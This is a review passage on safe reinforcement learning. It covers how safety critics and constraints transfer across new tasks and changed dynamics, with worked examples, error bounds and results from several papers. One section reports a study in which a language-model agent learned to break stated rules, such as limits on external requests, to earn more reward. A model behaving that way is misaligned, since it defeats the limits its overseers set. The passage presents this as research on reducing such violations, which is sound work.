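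For example, suppose a hovering craft needs a thrust of at least 0.4 to avoid a crash and its policy proposes 0.3. The closest safe thrust is 0.1 away, so the constraint has to exclude thrusts from 0.2 up to 0.4. It could wrongly allow a thrust of 0.1 without harm, because the craft would still use 0.4, which is closer to 0.3. But the critical set moves with the policy, as the paper warns. If a new task gives the craft a policy that proposes 0.1, the constraint allows that thrust and the craft crashes.

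Massiani and colleagues tested how many of the safe combinations of height and thrust a constraint learns under two policies, in a simple simulation of such a craft. The first policy always chose the same thrust at a given height. After 196 steps, including four failures, the constrained policy's actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of at most 2 percent of the range of possible thrusts, but the constraint had left out 43 percent of the safe combinations. The second policy chose its thrusts at random, and the constraint left out only 9 percent after 197 steps.

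The measured error was excessive caution, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the crash in the example. It matters for pretraining because it shows that a constraint can look nearly perfect in the source task when the source policy never exposes the constraint's mistakes. Random behaviour gave a constraint that should suit more policies, and it was easy to produce in a simulation with one state variable and one action variable. Covering a walking robot's possible postures and movements this way would take vastly more data.

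### Pretraining with no task at all

If the source reward narrows the data, one option is to remove the reward. Tseng tried this in a student project, building on the theory of safe value functions.

A *safe value function*, as Massiani and colleagues define it, combines reward and safety in a single function. Every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. They show how to create one by subtracting a penalty from the reward at each failure. In a deterministic environment where failure follows within T steps once it is unavoidable, some finite penalty is large enough, and any larger penalty also works. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sufficient penalty is

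[(1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + 1/γ] / γ^T.

The penalty has to grow with T to offset the discounting, as in the filter of Sue and colleagues. When γ, the ordinary reward discount, is 0.9, the penalty is about 23 for T = 10 and about 253 for T = 30.

The values inside the viability kernel depend on the task's reward, so this function can't be reused as is on a task with a different reward. The kernel's boundary can be reused because it depends only on the dynamics and the failure states. Massiani and colleagues prove that a threshold on the values recovers this boundary exactly if the penalty is large enough.

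A penalty can't generally enforce a risk limit above zero, which the ramp example needs. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is or take a gamble that earns a reward of 1 and always ends in failure. The discount is 0.1, and the task allows a discounted risk of 0.01, so the best policy gambles 10 percent of the time. The agent does best to always gamble if the penalty is below 10 and to never gamble if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture is equally good, so no penalty singles out the 10 percent policy. Geibel and Wysotzki's objection that a penalty doesn't let anyone set a limit on the risk therefore holds unless the limit is zero.

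#### A safety supervisor for two simulated tasks

Tseng (2021), in *Learning on Safe Value Functions*, first trained an agent with no task reward, only a penalty for failure and SAC's entropy bonus for varied actions. With a large enough penalty, an action that inevitably leads to failure should have a negative value, while a safe one collects the bonus and has a positive value. Tseng used the sign of the value to classify actions and called the result a safety supervisor.

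The proof behind this rule assumes that the entropy bonus is always positive, but with continuous actions it can be negative. A policy that is uniform over a range narrower than 1 has negative entropy, and the hovering craft in the first experiment has a thrust range of 0.8. Unless the program rescales the actions, a safe action could have a negative value and look dangerous.

In the second stage, the agent learned a task while taking only actions the supervisor approved. If the supervisor approved none, the program recorded a failure for training without carrying out an action, then reset the simulation. The baseline was an agent that learned the same task from scratch with an automatically adjusted penalty.

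| Environment | Target task | Runs | Failure rate with supervisor | Failure rate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering craft | Move from height 1.8 to height 1.3 | 50 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Pole on a cart | Drive 1.5 units to the right with the pole upright | 10 | 0.0312 | 0.6996 |

The cart's failure rate was about 22 times lower with the supervisor, though Tseng describes it as 33 times lower. The agent with the supervisor also learned faster in both environments. It ended with a similar reward on the first task and a higher reward on the second.

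The cart's remaining failures illustrate the coverage problem. They began when the agent accelerated to the right, towards the new goal, and reached state-action pairs that were rare or absent in the supervisor's training. In the source setting, the cart had no reason to go there. Tseng had also tested the supervisor by choosing at random among the actions it approved, and found that it misclassified dangerous actions as safe at a rate of 0.0004. This rate may not use the same unit as the failure rate, so the ratio between them means little. But the random test gave almost no sign of the failures that occurred when the agent pursued a goal. Tseng concludes that SAC didn't explore enough of the larger environment, even without a reward that kept it in one place.

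These results probably overstate what the supervisor contributes. The agent also inherited the first stage's policy and value function, so unlike the agent that learned from scratch, it began the cart task with some ability to balance a pole. No experiment separates this advantage from the effect of blocking actions. The resets also help, because a simulator can remove a cart from a hopeless position before the pole falls, while a physical robot that runs out of safe actions will usually fall. Tseng acknowledges that the resets contributed to the perfect result for the hovering craft. The table also leaves out the failures in the first stage.

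### Re-evaluating old policies on a new task

A safety critic stores one number for each state and action, which depends on both the policy and the definition of failure. *Successor features* represent the two separately, so a program can recalculate the value when the task changes. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses them to transfer policies under a safety constraint.

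The method describes each step by a list of features, φ, and assumes that the reward in every task is a weighted sum of them. The successor features ψ of a policy are the discounted totals of those features that it can expect after a given action. They satisfy a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward. Multiplying them by a new task's weights w gives the old policy's value on that task:

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

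Suppose the features record reaching room A, reaching room B and hitting a wall. After a certain action, an old policy has successor features of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. A task that rewards reaching room A uses the weights 1, 0 and 0, so the action's value is 0.6. For a task that rewards reaching room B, the value is 0.1. The weights 0, 0 and 1 give the discounted number of collisions, 0.2. If the features also recorded water, the same calculation would give the risk of stepping into it. The constraint can therefore change along with the reward, which SQRL doesn't allow. The dynamics must stay the same because ψ depends on them.

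Feng and colleagues start with several policies learned on earlier tasks. In each state, their agent, SFT-CoP, calculates how every action would turn out if it then followed each of those policies, and takes the action with the highest value of

Q_reward + λ · Q_safety.

Q_safety is higher for safer behaviour, and λ sets the weight given to safety. If one action has a reward value of 8 and a safety value of 5, and another has 6 and 9, the agent prefers the first when λ is below 0.5 and the second when it is above.

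Learning the right λ by practising the target task would cause the failures that the method is supposed to avoid. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate it from the old policies. They start with λ at 0, find the old policy with the best combined value, raise λ if that policy falls short of the safety requirement or lower it if the policy exceeds it, and repeat. (The printed formula compares the requirement with the reward value, which appears to be a misprint for the safety value.)

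They also prove a limit on how far the transferred policy can fall below the best possible one. The limit grows with the differences between the tasks' rewards and constraints, and with the errors in λ and the Q-functions. The contribution from the reward weights, for example, is multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 at a discount of 0.95, so small differences between tasks already make the limit loose. The limit also applies to reward and safety combined, so an unsafe policy could stay within it by earning enough extra reward.

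#### Fewer failures, but not none

Feng and colleagues tested SFT-CoP in a grid of four rooms with traps, on a two-jointed robot arm that had to avoid unsafe regions, and on a simulated robot crossing a room with hazards. In each environment, the agent learned a series of tasks. SFT-CoP failed less and earned more reward than two constrained methods that learned each task from scratch. It also generally failed less than a method that used successor features but added the cost to the reward. It still failed sometimes because the agent explored while learning.

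In the four rooms, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, but failures increased when λ was estimated less often. The failure counts appear only in charts, so the size of these effects is hard to judge precisely.

One comparison comes close to the ramp example. When an unsafe region caused a failure only 5 or 3.5 percent of the time, SFT-CoP was about as safe as an earlier method that avoids unpredictable returns. But the earlier method also avoided unpredictable rewards, so it ignored objects that gave a reward 5 percent of the time, while SFT-CoP collected them.

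Even with successor features, the method still depends on the old policies. If none of those policies uses the ramp more than once, each of them predicts a risk of about 5 percent after a crossing. The new agent repeats the calculation in every state and could cross again each time. The method also applies the safety requirement afresh in each state without tracking the risk already taken, so it could approve a series of crossings whose total risk is too high. A high enough λ would prevent this by making each crossing unattractive, but a λ estimated from cautious policies may be too low. The experiments don't test this case.

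### Safety training across language-model tasks

The ramp example assumes that a new reward can make an agent rely on a behavior it previously used only occasionally. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) provides evidence that this happens in language-model agents. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated workflows where breaking a stated rule could earn more reward than any permitted strategy. In one workflow, the agent had to complete computing jobs within a stated limit on external requests. The original model gained reward by breaking that limit in 12.5 percent of runs. After training on the task reward alone, it did so in 70.8 percent.

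Shen also trained a version that lost 1 point of reward if it broke a rule at any time during a run. To test whether the effect transferred, Shen trained one model with this penalty and another without it, both only on a task about repairing software and publishing evidence that it passed its checks. Both then attempted 32 new instances of a resource-allocation task that neither had trained on. The model without the penalty committed profitable violations in 28 of 62 runs (45.2 percent), and the model with it did so in 17 of 62 (27.4 percent). When the instructions allowed more resources, the model trained with the penalty also did more useful work, scoring 0.646 compared with 0.572 for the other model, so it hadn't just learned to do less.

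Training on resource tasks also helped on a different kind of workflow, where the rules about evidence changed partway through. Shen found that the penalty raised the share of these runs completed without a violation from 53.1 to 89.1 percent, and both models finished all the work. In a variant where receiving an approval created new obligations, the share rose from 27.1 to 62.5 percent.

In these transfers, the available actions and the rules change as well as the reward. But only the policy is transferred. The penalty changed how the model behaves, and no safety Q-function scored or blocked its actions on the new task. A critic would have to detect violations of rules it hadn't trained on, under a policy that behaves differently, and comparing two versions of one model doesn't test whether it can.

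## When the dynamics change: error bounds and robust pretraining

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. If it brakes as hard as the floor's grip allows, it stops within v²/(2μg) metres, where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 0.25 metres when μ is 0.8 and about 0.51 metres when μ is 0.4. A critic trained on the first surface learns that the vehicle can keep going at full speed until the wall is about 0.25 metres away. If the critic stays frozen when the vehicle moves to the second surface, it still rates driving on at 0.3 metres as safe, although the vehicle can no longer stop in time. Even under full braking from there, the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second.

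The opposite change only makes the critic too cautious. If it was trained at μ = 0.4 and the real floor has μ = 0.8, the vehicle brakes about 0.25 metres earlier than necessary, which wastes time but doesn't cause a collision. With other kinds of failure, it can be harder to tell which change is dangerous. More grip shortens a stop but can also tip a tall robot over in a turn. Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction of their robot's feet, which may have made falls less likely.

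A longer stopping distance can also make the safety discount too low. Suppose each control step lasts 0.05 seconds, and one action takes the vehicle just past the last point where it could have stopped. With full braking, the collision comes about 5 steps later on the first surface and about 10 on the slippery one. At a discount of 0.7, the correct scores for that action are about 0.17 and 0.03, respectively. With a threshold of 0.1, even a critic retrained perfectly on the slippery floor would approve the action.

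### How wrong a frozen critic can be

If a critic is exact for one policy in the source setting, and the policy and definition of failure stay the same in the target task, the critic's error there comes only from the change in dynamics. One measure of that change is *total variation*, the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of next states. If a robot slips after an action 1 percent of the time in the source setting and 3 percent of the time in the target task, and nothing else changes, the total variation is 0.02.

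Let δ be the largest total variation for any state and action, and Δ the critic's largest error. In a failure state, the correct score is 1 in both settings, so there is no error. In a safe state, the score is γ times the expected score at the next step, and this expectation can be wrong for two reasons. The next states have different probabilities, which changes the expected score by at most δ because all scores lie between 0 and 1. The scores of those next states can also be wrong, by at most Δ. Therefore

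Δ ≤ γ(δ + Δ), which rearranges to Δ ≤ γδ / (1 − γ).

With δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.7, the error is at most 0.047, so lowering the threshold to 0.053 guarantees that the true score stays below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.98, which is useless because two scores can never differ by more than 1.

The errors can be that large when the discount is high. Suppose a robot never falls in the source setting but has a 2 percent chance of falling at every step in the target task. The frozen critic gives every action a score of 0, while the correct score is γδ / (1 − γ + γδ). The table compares this error with the limit and shows how many steps before an unavoidable failure the critic's score crosses a threshold of 0.1.

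| Safety discount | Warning of certain failure | Limit on the error | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 steps | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 6 steps | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 0.85 | 14 steps | 0.113 | 0.102 |
| 0.9 | 21 steps | 0.180 | 0.153 |
| 0.99 | 229 steps | 1.980 | 0.664 |

A critic with a longer horizon is therefore more sensitive to changes in the dynamics, because small errors add up over more steps. The vehicle on the slippery floor needs about ten steps of warning. A discount of 0.8 provides that, but the error bound is then 0.08, which is most of the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 to compensate would make the critic reject any action with more than a 2.5 percent chance of immediate failure.

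A small error at a low discount doesn't mean the agent is safe, either. At a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, even an exact critic would approve every action of the robot in the example.

The same bound applies to the lowest achievable risk, Q\*, because taking the minimum over actions can't increase the largest difference between two sets of scores. The bound doesn't cover the critic's errors in the source setting. For an ordinary safety critic, it also leaves out the effect of the policy change that usually comes with a new task.

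#### Small shifts in deterministic systems

The bound is useless if the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose an action moves a vehicle exactly 10 centimetres in the source setting and 9.9 in the target task. The two settings never produce the same next state, so δ is 1, just as it would be if the vehicle had ended up in another room. At γ = 0.7, the limit is then 2.3. This restriction is serious because many robot simulators are deterministic apart from any noise that researchers add.

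A better measure for such systems takes account of how far apart the next states are. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the outcomes of one setting to match those of the other. For the vehicle, it is 1 millimetre. They prove that a policy's expected cost in the real environment is at most its average cost in simulation plus

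γL / (1 − γ) × the average Wasserstein distance,

where the second average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change between nearby states.

The derivation above gives a similar limit for a critic, with Lw in place of δ, where w is the largest Wasserstein distance. Suppose γ is 0.7 and w is 1 millimetre. If the risk rises from 0 to 1 over 10 centimetres, L is 10 per metre and the error is at most 0.023. If the risk rises from 0 to 1 over 1 millimetre, L is 1,000 per metre and the limit is 2.3 again. Risk often rises this sharply near a failure. For example, a vehicle that brakes a millimetre too late touches the wall. As and colleagues also acknowledge that L and the distance between simulation and reality are unknown without data from the real system.

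### Guides trained with disturbances

If the target dynamics are unknown, one can prepare an agent for many possible dynamics. Zubia and colleagues did this with Yang and colleagues' guide method. In that method, a safe policy trained without a task reward takes over when a student becomes unsafe.

Their theorem keeps the original method's conditions on actions, cost budgets and the mapping from target states to source states. It also requires the possible target dynamics to be a bounded distance apart and the mapping to preserve this boundedness. Under these conditions, for some distance r, a guide that is safe under all dynamics within r of the source dynamics is also safe under all possible target dynamics.

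The proof sets r to the distance between the source dynamics and the farthest target dynamics, after the mapping has translated them. A guide that is safe everywhere within r is therefore safe in the target task almost by definition. This result is a reason to train robust guides, but it doesn't establish how large r is. Zubia and colleagues also point out that a guide that robust may not exist. If distance is measured by total variation, any shift between deterministic systems would make r equal to 1, so the guide would have to be safe under all possible dynamics.

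In practice, they disturbed the guide's actions during training, on the grounds that a change in mass or friction acts like a disturbance. With random noise, the robot carries out

(1 − α) · guide's action + α · noise.

If α is 0.29, the guide's action is full throttle (1.0), and the noise is −1, then the robot applies a throttle of 0.42. In the adversarial version, the noise comes from a second policy trained to maximise cost. The third method rewards the guide for the entropy of its policy, so that it learns to stay safe while varying its own actions. The adversary seems the closest match to a change in physics, because it can push in the same direction for as long as that does damage, much as a slippery floor weakens every stop. Random noise partly cancels out over many steps.

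#### Results on 64 combinations of mass and friction

Zubia and colleagues trained guides in three simulated environments. The first had one hazard in the centre, the second had five, and the third had eight hazards and eight vases. In the last two, the objects changed places every epoch. They tested each guide on an 8-by-8 grid of mass and friction values, each ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times the value used in training. The table gives the expected cost under the worst of the 64 combinations for guides trained with random noise.

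| Noise (α) | First environment (budget 5) | Second environment (budget 8) | Third environment (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 | 353.3 | 635.0 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 692.8 | 725.0 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

In the first environment, noise of 0.29 reduced the worst-case cost from 805.1 to 3.2. In the third, the same noise raised it from 536.9 to 859.0. Only two of these guides, both in the first environment, stayed within their budget under the worst dynamics.

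The adversary did no better than random noise in these runs. Its lowest worst-case costs in the three environments were 38.5, 211.4 and 166.4, all higher than the lowest with random noise. Entropy bonuses with a weight of 0.1 or more prevented the guide from learning a proper policy.

All these costs come from a single batch of guides, so Zubia and colleagues warn against using them to compare levels of noise, and claim only that some of their guides are more robust than others. Two of the results also suggest that chance matters a lot. In the first environment, a guide listed with an entropy weight of 0 had a worst-case cost of 147.4, while the guide listed with no action noise had 805.1. Neither should have had any disturbance in training, so if their training was otherwise identical, the difference is due to chance.

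#### From a robust guide to a safe student

A guide's robustness in the source task didn't ensure a good safety jump-start in the target task. The guide with a worst-case cost of 3.2 had a worst-case jump-start of +195 percent when its student sampled actions from a distribution. Under the least favourable dynamics, this student began with almost three times the cost of a similar student learning from scratch. With students that chose actions deterministically, apart from exploration noise, the same guide's worst-case jump-start was −62.8 percent.

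The guide may have had too little practice at rescues, since a guide that keeps far from hazards rarely has to escape them. Zubia and colleagues similarly argue that a guide that explores and takes more risks may be more useful to a student than a very conservative one.

They then trained students fully in the second environment, with 1.5 times the original mass and half the friction, the combination that appeared hardest for the guides on average. With the guide trained at a noise level of 0.29, the student had a jump-start close to −100 percent and was safe from the start. It also began with a much higher return than a student with the original, non-robust guide. But this robust guide's worst jump-start on the grid was +86.2 percent for students with random policies and −55.8 percent for those with deterministic policies. The transfer therefore went less well under some dynamics that were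 easier for the guides themselves.

As with the original guides, the student doesn't inherit the guide's critic, so these experiments don't show whether that critic would be accurate under the new dynamics. A guide could drive safely on a slippery floor by always staying away from the wall, even if its critic had never learned what happens close to it.

The training method could still help a critic. Disturbed actions lead to more varied states, which improves coverage. The critic's scores also include the risk that a disturbance causes a failure. Suppose driving on at 0.3 metres from the wall leads to a collision only when noise weakens the brakes. A critic trained without noise would score that action 0, while one trained with noise would give it a positive score. That score would exceed the threshold only if the noise caused collisions often enough during training.

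### Randomised simulators

*Domain randomisation* draws the simulator's friction, mass and other physical parameters at random during training. This is a standard way to prepare policies for unfamiliar dynamics, but a critic trained this way learns the average risk across simulators. Suppose the critic's inputs don't identify the floor a vehicle is on, and only one training floor in 20 is as slippery as the target. An action that always causes a collision on that floor and never on the others has an average score of at most 0.05, so it passes a threshold of 0.1.

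As and colleagues observed this kind of underestimate when they trained policies with a limit on average cost across randomised simulators, then tested them in simulations with different dynamics. Policies trained with this ordinary randomisation exceeded the cost budget in all six tasks, as did policies trained on a single version of the simulator. The researchers attribute such violations both to averaging cost across simulators and to the simulators' inaccuracy.

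Their own method, SPiDR, adds a cost for disagreement between simulators. At each step, it predicts the next state under several sets of physical parameters and adds the variance of these predictions, multiplied by a weight λ, to the cost. Braking gently enough for even the most slippery floor has the same result on every floor, so it adds no penalty. Hard braking has different results on different floors, so the penalty favors slowing down early. SPiDR stayed within the budget in all six tasks. In the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of predictions, eight were enough to keep the policy safe.

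The safety guarantee requires a large enough λ. It also assumes that disagreement among simulators reflects their distance from reality, which could fail if they all leave out the same effect. Still, SPiDR was the only method to stay within budget in one such test, a race-car task where the training simulator lacked some effects present at test time.

A critic could learn from the same penalised cost, but its scores would no longer be probabilities of failure, and it would need a new threshold. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, also object that randomisation and SPiDR don't certify that a particular policy is safe in a particular environment. Their method instead tests each new policy on data that an older, safe policy has collected in the real environment, so it needs such a policy to start.

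#### A critic tested on unfamiliar terrain

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) measured how well a critic trained with randomisation works on a new kind of terrain. The critic estimates the probability that a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for a fixed number of steps. It consists of five networks and uses the more pessimistic of their predictions. They trained it on flat ground, with random variation in physical parameters, sensor noise and control delays, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes than in training.

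| Measure | Flat ground | Uneven ground |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted to be safe | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Safe episodes predicted to be unsafe | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| Average warning before a failure | 30.0 steps | 24.8 steps |

The critic missed more than twice as many failures on the unfamiliar terrain, and its warnings came about a tenth of a second later. False alarms became slightly less common, so its errors shifted toward the more dangerous kind. These figures warrant some caution, because Ju and colleagues also report accuracies of 61.6 and 58.0 percent. A critic that misclassifies fewer than a fifth of both the safe and the unsafe episodes should be more than 80 percent accurate.

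The critic still helped. When a filter adjusted the policy's actions to improve predicted safety, the robot completed more episodes than one trained with randomisation alone. The task was walking throughout, so the experiment tests a change in dynamics but not a new task.

Ju and colleagues also varied how far ahead the critic predicted, from 1 step to 50. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, generally worked best under the changed conditions. Critics with short horizons missed failures that developed over several steps. With a 50-step horizon, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too conservative, which lowered returns and sometimes the success rate. This trade-off resembles the one in the error bound, although some of the difficulty here came from learning to predict further ahead.

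Another experiment compared a critic that scored states with one that scored states and actions together, as a Q-function does. The first relied on the simulator's standard physics to predict which state an action would lead to, while the second learned the effects of the randomised dynamics directly. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the standard physics sometimes predicted a sharp drop in safety that didn't happen, so the filter intervened unnecessarily. The second critic was more robust to pushes and new terrain, but did worse when the robot's actions often had large random errors.

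### Training the critic against an adversary

A critic can also learn the worst-case risk instead of the average. Many methods for this come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that calculates from which states a system can stay safe. The critic in this approach predicts a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, instead of a probability. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation for deterministic dynamics:

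V(s) = min{ h(s), max V(f(s,a)) }.

Here h(s) is the current margin, which is negative in a failure state, f(s,a) is the next state, and the maximum is over actions. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible. To prepare for unknown dynamics, researchers add an adversary that chooses a disturbance d after each action:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s,a,d)) }.

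*MAGICS* (2024) applies soft actor-critic to a discounted version of this problem. The critic learns the value, the controller is trained to raise it, and the disturbance policy is trained to lower it. In one simulated environment, the controller acts on six joints of a two-legged running robot while the disturbance policy applies additional torques to its paws.

Suppose the vehicle is 0.4 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, on a floor where μ is 0.8. It can stop with 0.15 metres to spare. The margin falls to 0.06 metres if an adversary can reduce μ to 0.6, and to −0.11 metres if it can reduce μ to 0.4, in which case the critic classifies the situation as unsafe. It doesn't matter how rare such a slippery floor is, which solves the problem of averaging. The undiscounted margin also doesn't shrink for later failures, so the critic doesn't need a longer horizon for a longer stop. But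 this approach requires a graded measure of safety, while SQRL needs only a label for each failure.

An exact critic of this kind is safe to use in the target task if the adversary's options include the target dynamics, so the main difficulty is choosing those options. If the adversary can reduce μ to 0.1, the stopping distance is about 2 metres, and even on an ordinary floor the vehicle has to stay that far from every wall or drive more slowly. Wide ranges have a similar drawback in ordinary randomisation, where *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes the resulting policies as robust but inefficient.

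#### Adversaries that are too strong

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adversary that always chooses an extreme snowstorm and a high initial speed. The car loses its grip whatever it does, so all policies look equally bad and the agent learns nothing about milder weather. Choosing the weather uniformly at random instead makes the agent slower to learn how to handle icy roads, and it performs worse on them.

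Their method looks for conditions that are difficult but possible. Because they assume deterministic dynamics, one safe run proves that a set of conditions is manageable, but a failed run doesn't prove that it's unmanageable, since a better policy might have succeeded. They train on the hardest conditions that the agent has survived at least once, on conditions it hasn't yet solved, and on the original mixture. In one simulation, a hopping robot had to recover after starting near a small gap between platforms, and the method eventually used a third of its samples on that gap. Across their tests, the resulting policies safely handled over 50 percent more of the challenging conditions than policies from the best existing method.

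So and colleagues train policies, not critics. Unlike a policy, a critic needs examples of situations where failure is unavoidable, because it has to recognise them. But if the adversary can make failure unavoidable in every situation, the critic will predict failure for every action, and a mask based on it will block all of them.

The range of disturbances is even harder to choose when the critic works with a world model learned from camera images. Unlike a floor's friction, the numbers in a learned model generally have no physical meaning, and a small change to them can represent something impossible. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, illustrate this with a simulated car whose steering may reverse at random. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe, because reversing a steering angle of zero has no effect. But an adversary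 that can choose any nearby state in the model might still choose one in which the car turns into the obstacle, and the critic would then reject a safe action.

Seo and Bajcsy therefore restrict the adversary to next states that are close to the model's predictions and resemble its training data. They set the size of this range with conformal prediction, which uses recorded examples to choose a range that covers a specified share of outcomes. Their approach protects against uncertainty that appears in the recorded data, such as variation in friction or mass, but a floor more slippery than any in the data could still fall outside the range.

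Training the controller and the adversary together can also be unstable, because each has to adapt while the other changes. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids this by learning both policies with supervised learning. This is possible because, in the systems it covers, the best action and the worst disturbance are both at the limits of what is allowed. For the braking vehicle, these are full braking and the lowest possible friction. The paper reports more stable training than existing learning-based methods and accurate values in high-dimensional systems, so at least some of the difficulty of adversarial pretraining seems to come from the algorithm rather than the worst-case objective.

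## Adapting a pretrained critic with a little data from the new environment

A critic trained for the worst possible dynamics stays cautious even where conditions are mild. The alternative is to pretrain the critic so that a small sample of data from a new environment corrects its initial errors. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) does this for the kind of critic that SQRL and Recovery RL use. It assumes that logs exist from several environments with the same states, actions and definition of failure but different dynamics, such as accident records from a robot's earlier deployments. For example, if a motor loses power, a fall still counts as a failure, but different movements lead to it.

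### Pretraining for a quick correction

The obvious way to use such logs is to pool them, train one critic on everything and fine-tune it on the new data. MESA instead uses model-agnostic meta-learning, which searches for parameters from which fine-tuning works well. Each round of pretraining has two steps:

- In the inner step, the program draws five logs. For each one, it copies the critic's parameters ψ and takes a single gradient step that reduces the copy's error on that log: ψ′ = ψ − α₁∇L(ψ), where L is the squared difference between the two sides of the critic's equation.
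- In the outer step, it measures the error of each adapted copy on that copy's own environment, then moves the original ψ in the direction that reduces the sum of these errors. It discards the copies.

The outer step doesn't reward ψ for predicting well, only for predicting well after one correction.

A simple example shows the difference from pooling. Suppose a critic has one adjustable number, the distance from a wall at which it starts to warn a vehicle, and the right value is 0.25 metres on a floor with good grip and 0.51 metres on a slippery one. Errors on the slippery floor count four times as much in the loss, so one gradient step removes 80 percent of the error there and only 20 percent on the other floor.

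| Pretraining | Starting value | Error after one step, good grip | Error after one step, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.458 m | 0.166 m | 0.010 m |
| Meta-learned | 0.302 m | 0.042 m | 0.042 m |

Meta-learning starts closer to the environment where the critic adapts more slowly, without accounting for which errors are dangerous. In this example, it fixes the excessive caution on the good floor, but the critic now warns 4 centimetres too late on the slippery floor instead of 1. The squared error in MESA likewise gives equal penalties to scores that are too low or too high by the same amount.

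### Correcting the critic and using it

In the second phase, MESA updates the critic with 500 ordinary gradient steps (100 in the navigation tasks) on a small log from the new environment. It also trains a recovery policy on this log. In the third phase, the agent learns its task, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic scores the agent's proposed action above the threshold, as in Recovery RL. The critic and the recovery policy both keep learning during this phase.

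In the pseudocode, the agent adds new experience to the small log and doesn't use the older logs again. The small log therefore has to supply the early examples of failure that keep the critic from forgetting. The pseudocode also has the agent store the proposed action for the critic and the executed action for the task policy, which is the reverse of what Recovery RL does. This is probably a misprint, since Luo and colleagues say they follow Recovery RL.

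The logs contain many violations, so the critic starts out pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to avoid this pessimism in SQRL, but Luo's group considers it desirable because it prevents failures early on and fades as the critic learns about the new policy.

### Where meta-learning helped

The experiments used five simulated environments. In the last two, HalfCheetah (a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane) and Ant (a four-legged robot), the running robot loses all power in one joint. None of the changes is directly visible in the agent's observations.

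| Environment | What changes | Training logs | Steps per training log (violations) | Steps in the new log (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Response to actions | 20–25 | 10,000 (680) | about 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | Response to actions | 20–25 | 10,000 (1,200) | about 200 (36) |
| Pole on a cart | Length of the pole | 20 | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah | Which joint has no power | 4 | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
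| Ant | Which joint has no power | 3 | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

The logs from the new environment are 10 to 100 times smaller than each training log. Over five random seeds, MESA had up to 50% fewer violations in the target task than earlier methods, with similar task performance.

The most informative baseline is a critic pretrained on the pooled logs, since it had the same data and the same second and third phases as MESA. In the navigation tasks, MESA had only slightly fewer violations than this critic. Luo and colleagues suggest that the change in dynamics hardly altered which behaviour was safe, particularly in the second task, so one critic could work for every version. On the cart, MESA did about as well as the other methods. It had a clear advantage on HalfCheetah and Ant, where a movement that is safe with one dead joint may cause a fall with another, and a pooled critic's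 estimate falls somewhere between the two cases.

Another MESA experiment used HalfCheetah with joints that kept between 50 and 95 percent of their power, although the training logs contained only complete joint failures. MESA again had fewer violations than the pooled critic and performed the task better. These partial faults were unfamiliar but not necessarily harder than complete failures, since a joint with 95 percent of its power is nearly healthy.

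In these experiments, the dynamics changed much more than the task. The logs for the cart and the two running robots came from agents trained in the source environments, presumably on the same task the new agent had to learn. None of the experiments kept the critic frozen after the second phase, so they can't separate the benefit of the small log from the benefit of updating the critic during the task.

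### What the adaptation data would cost

The violation counts for the target task leave out the violations in the new log. This doesn't bias the comparison with the pooled critic, which used the same log, but it matters when deciding whether to use such a method on a real machine.

For HalfCheetah and Ant, Luo and colleagues collected the log with a random policy and let each episode continue after a violation, so a robot that lies with its head on the floor for 50 steps adds 50 violations. At 20 steps per second, the HalfCheetah log would last 33 minutes, with the head on the floor for two of them. The Ant log would be equally long, with the torso on the floor for more than nine minutes.

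The paper doesn't report the number of separate falls, which must be lower than the number of violating steps. If HalfCheetah's 2,400 violations came from a fifth as many falls, collecting the log would take 480 falls. A method that halves the falls in the target task would then reduce the total only if the robot would otherwise have fallen more than 960 times in that task. A physical robot would probably have broken long before that.

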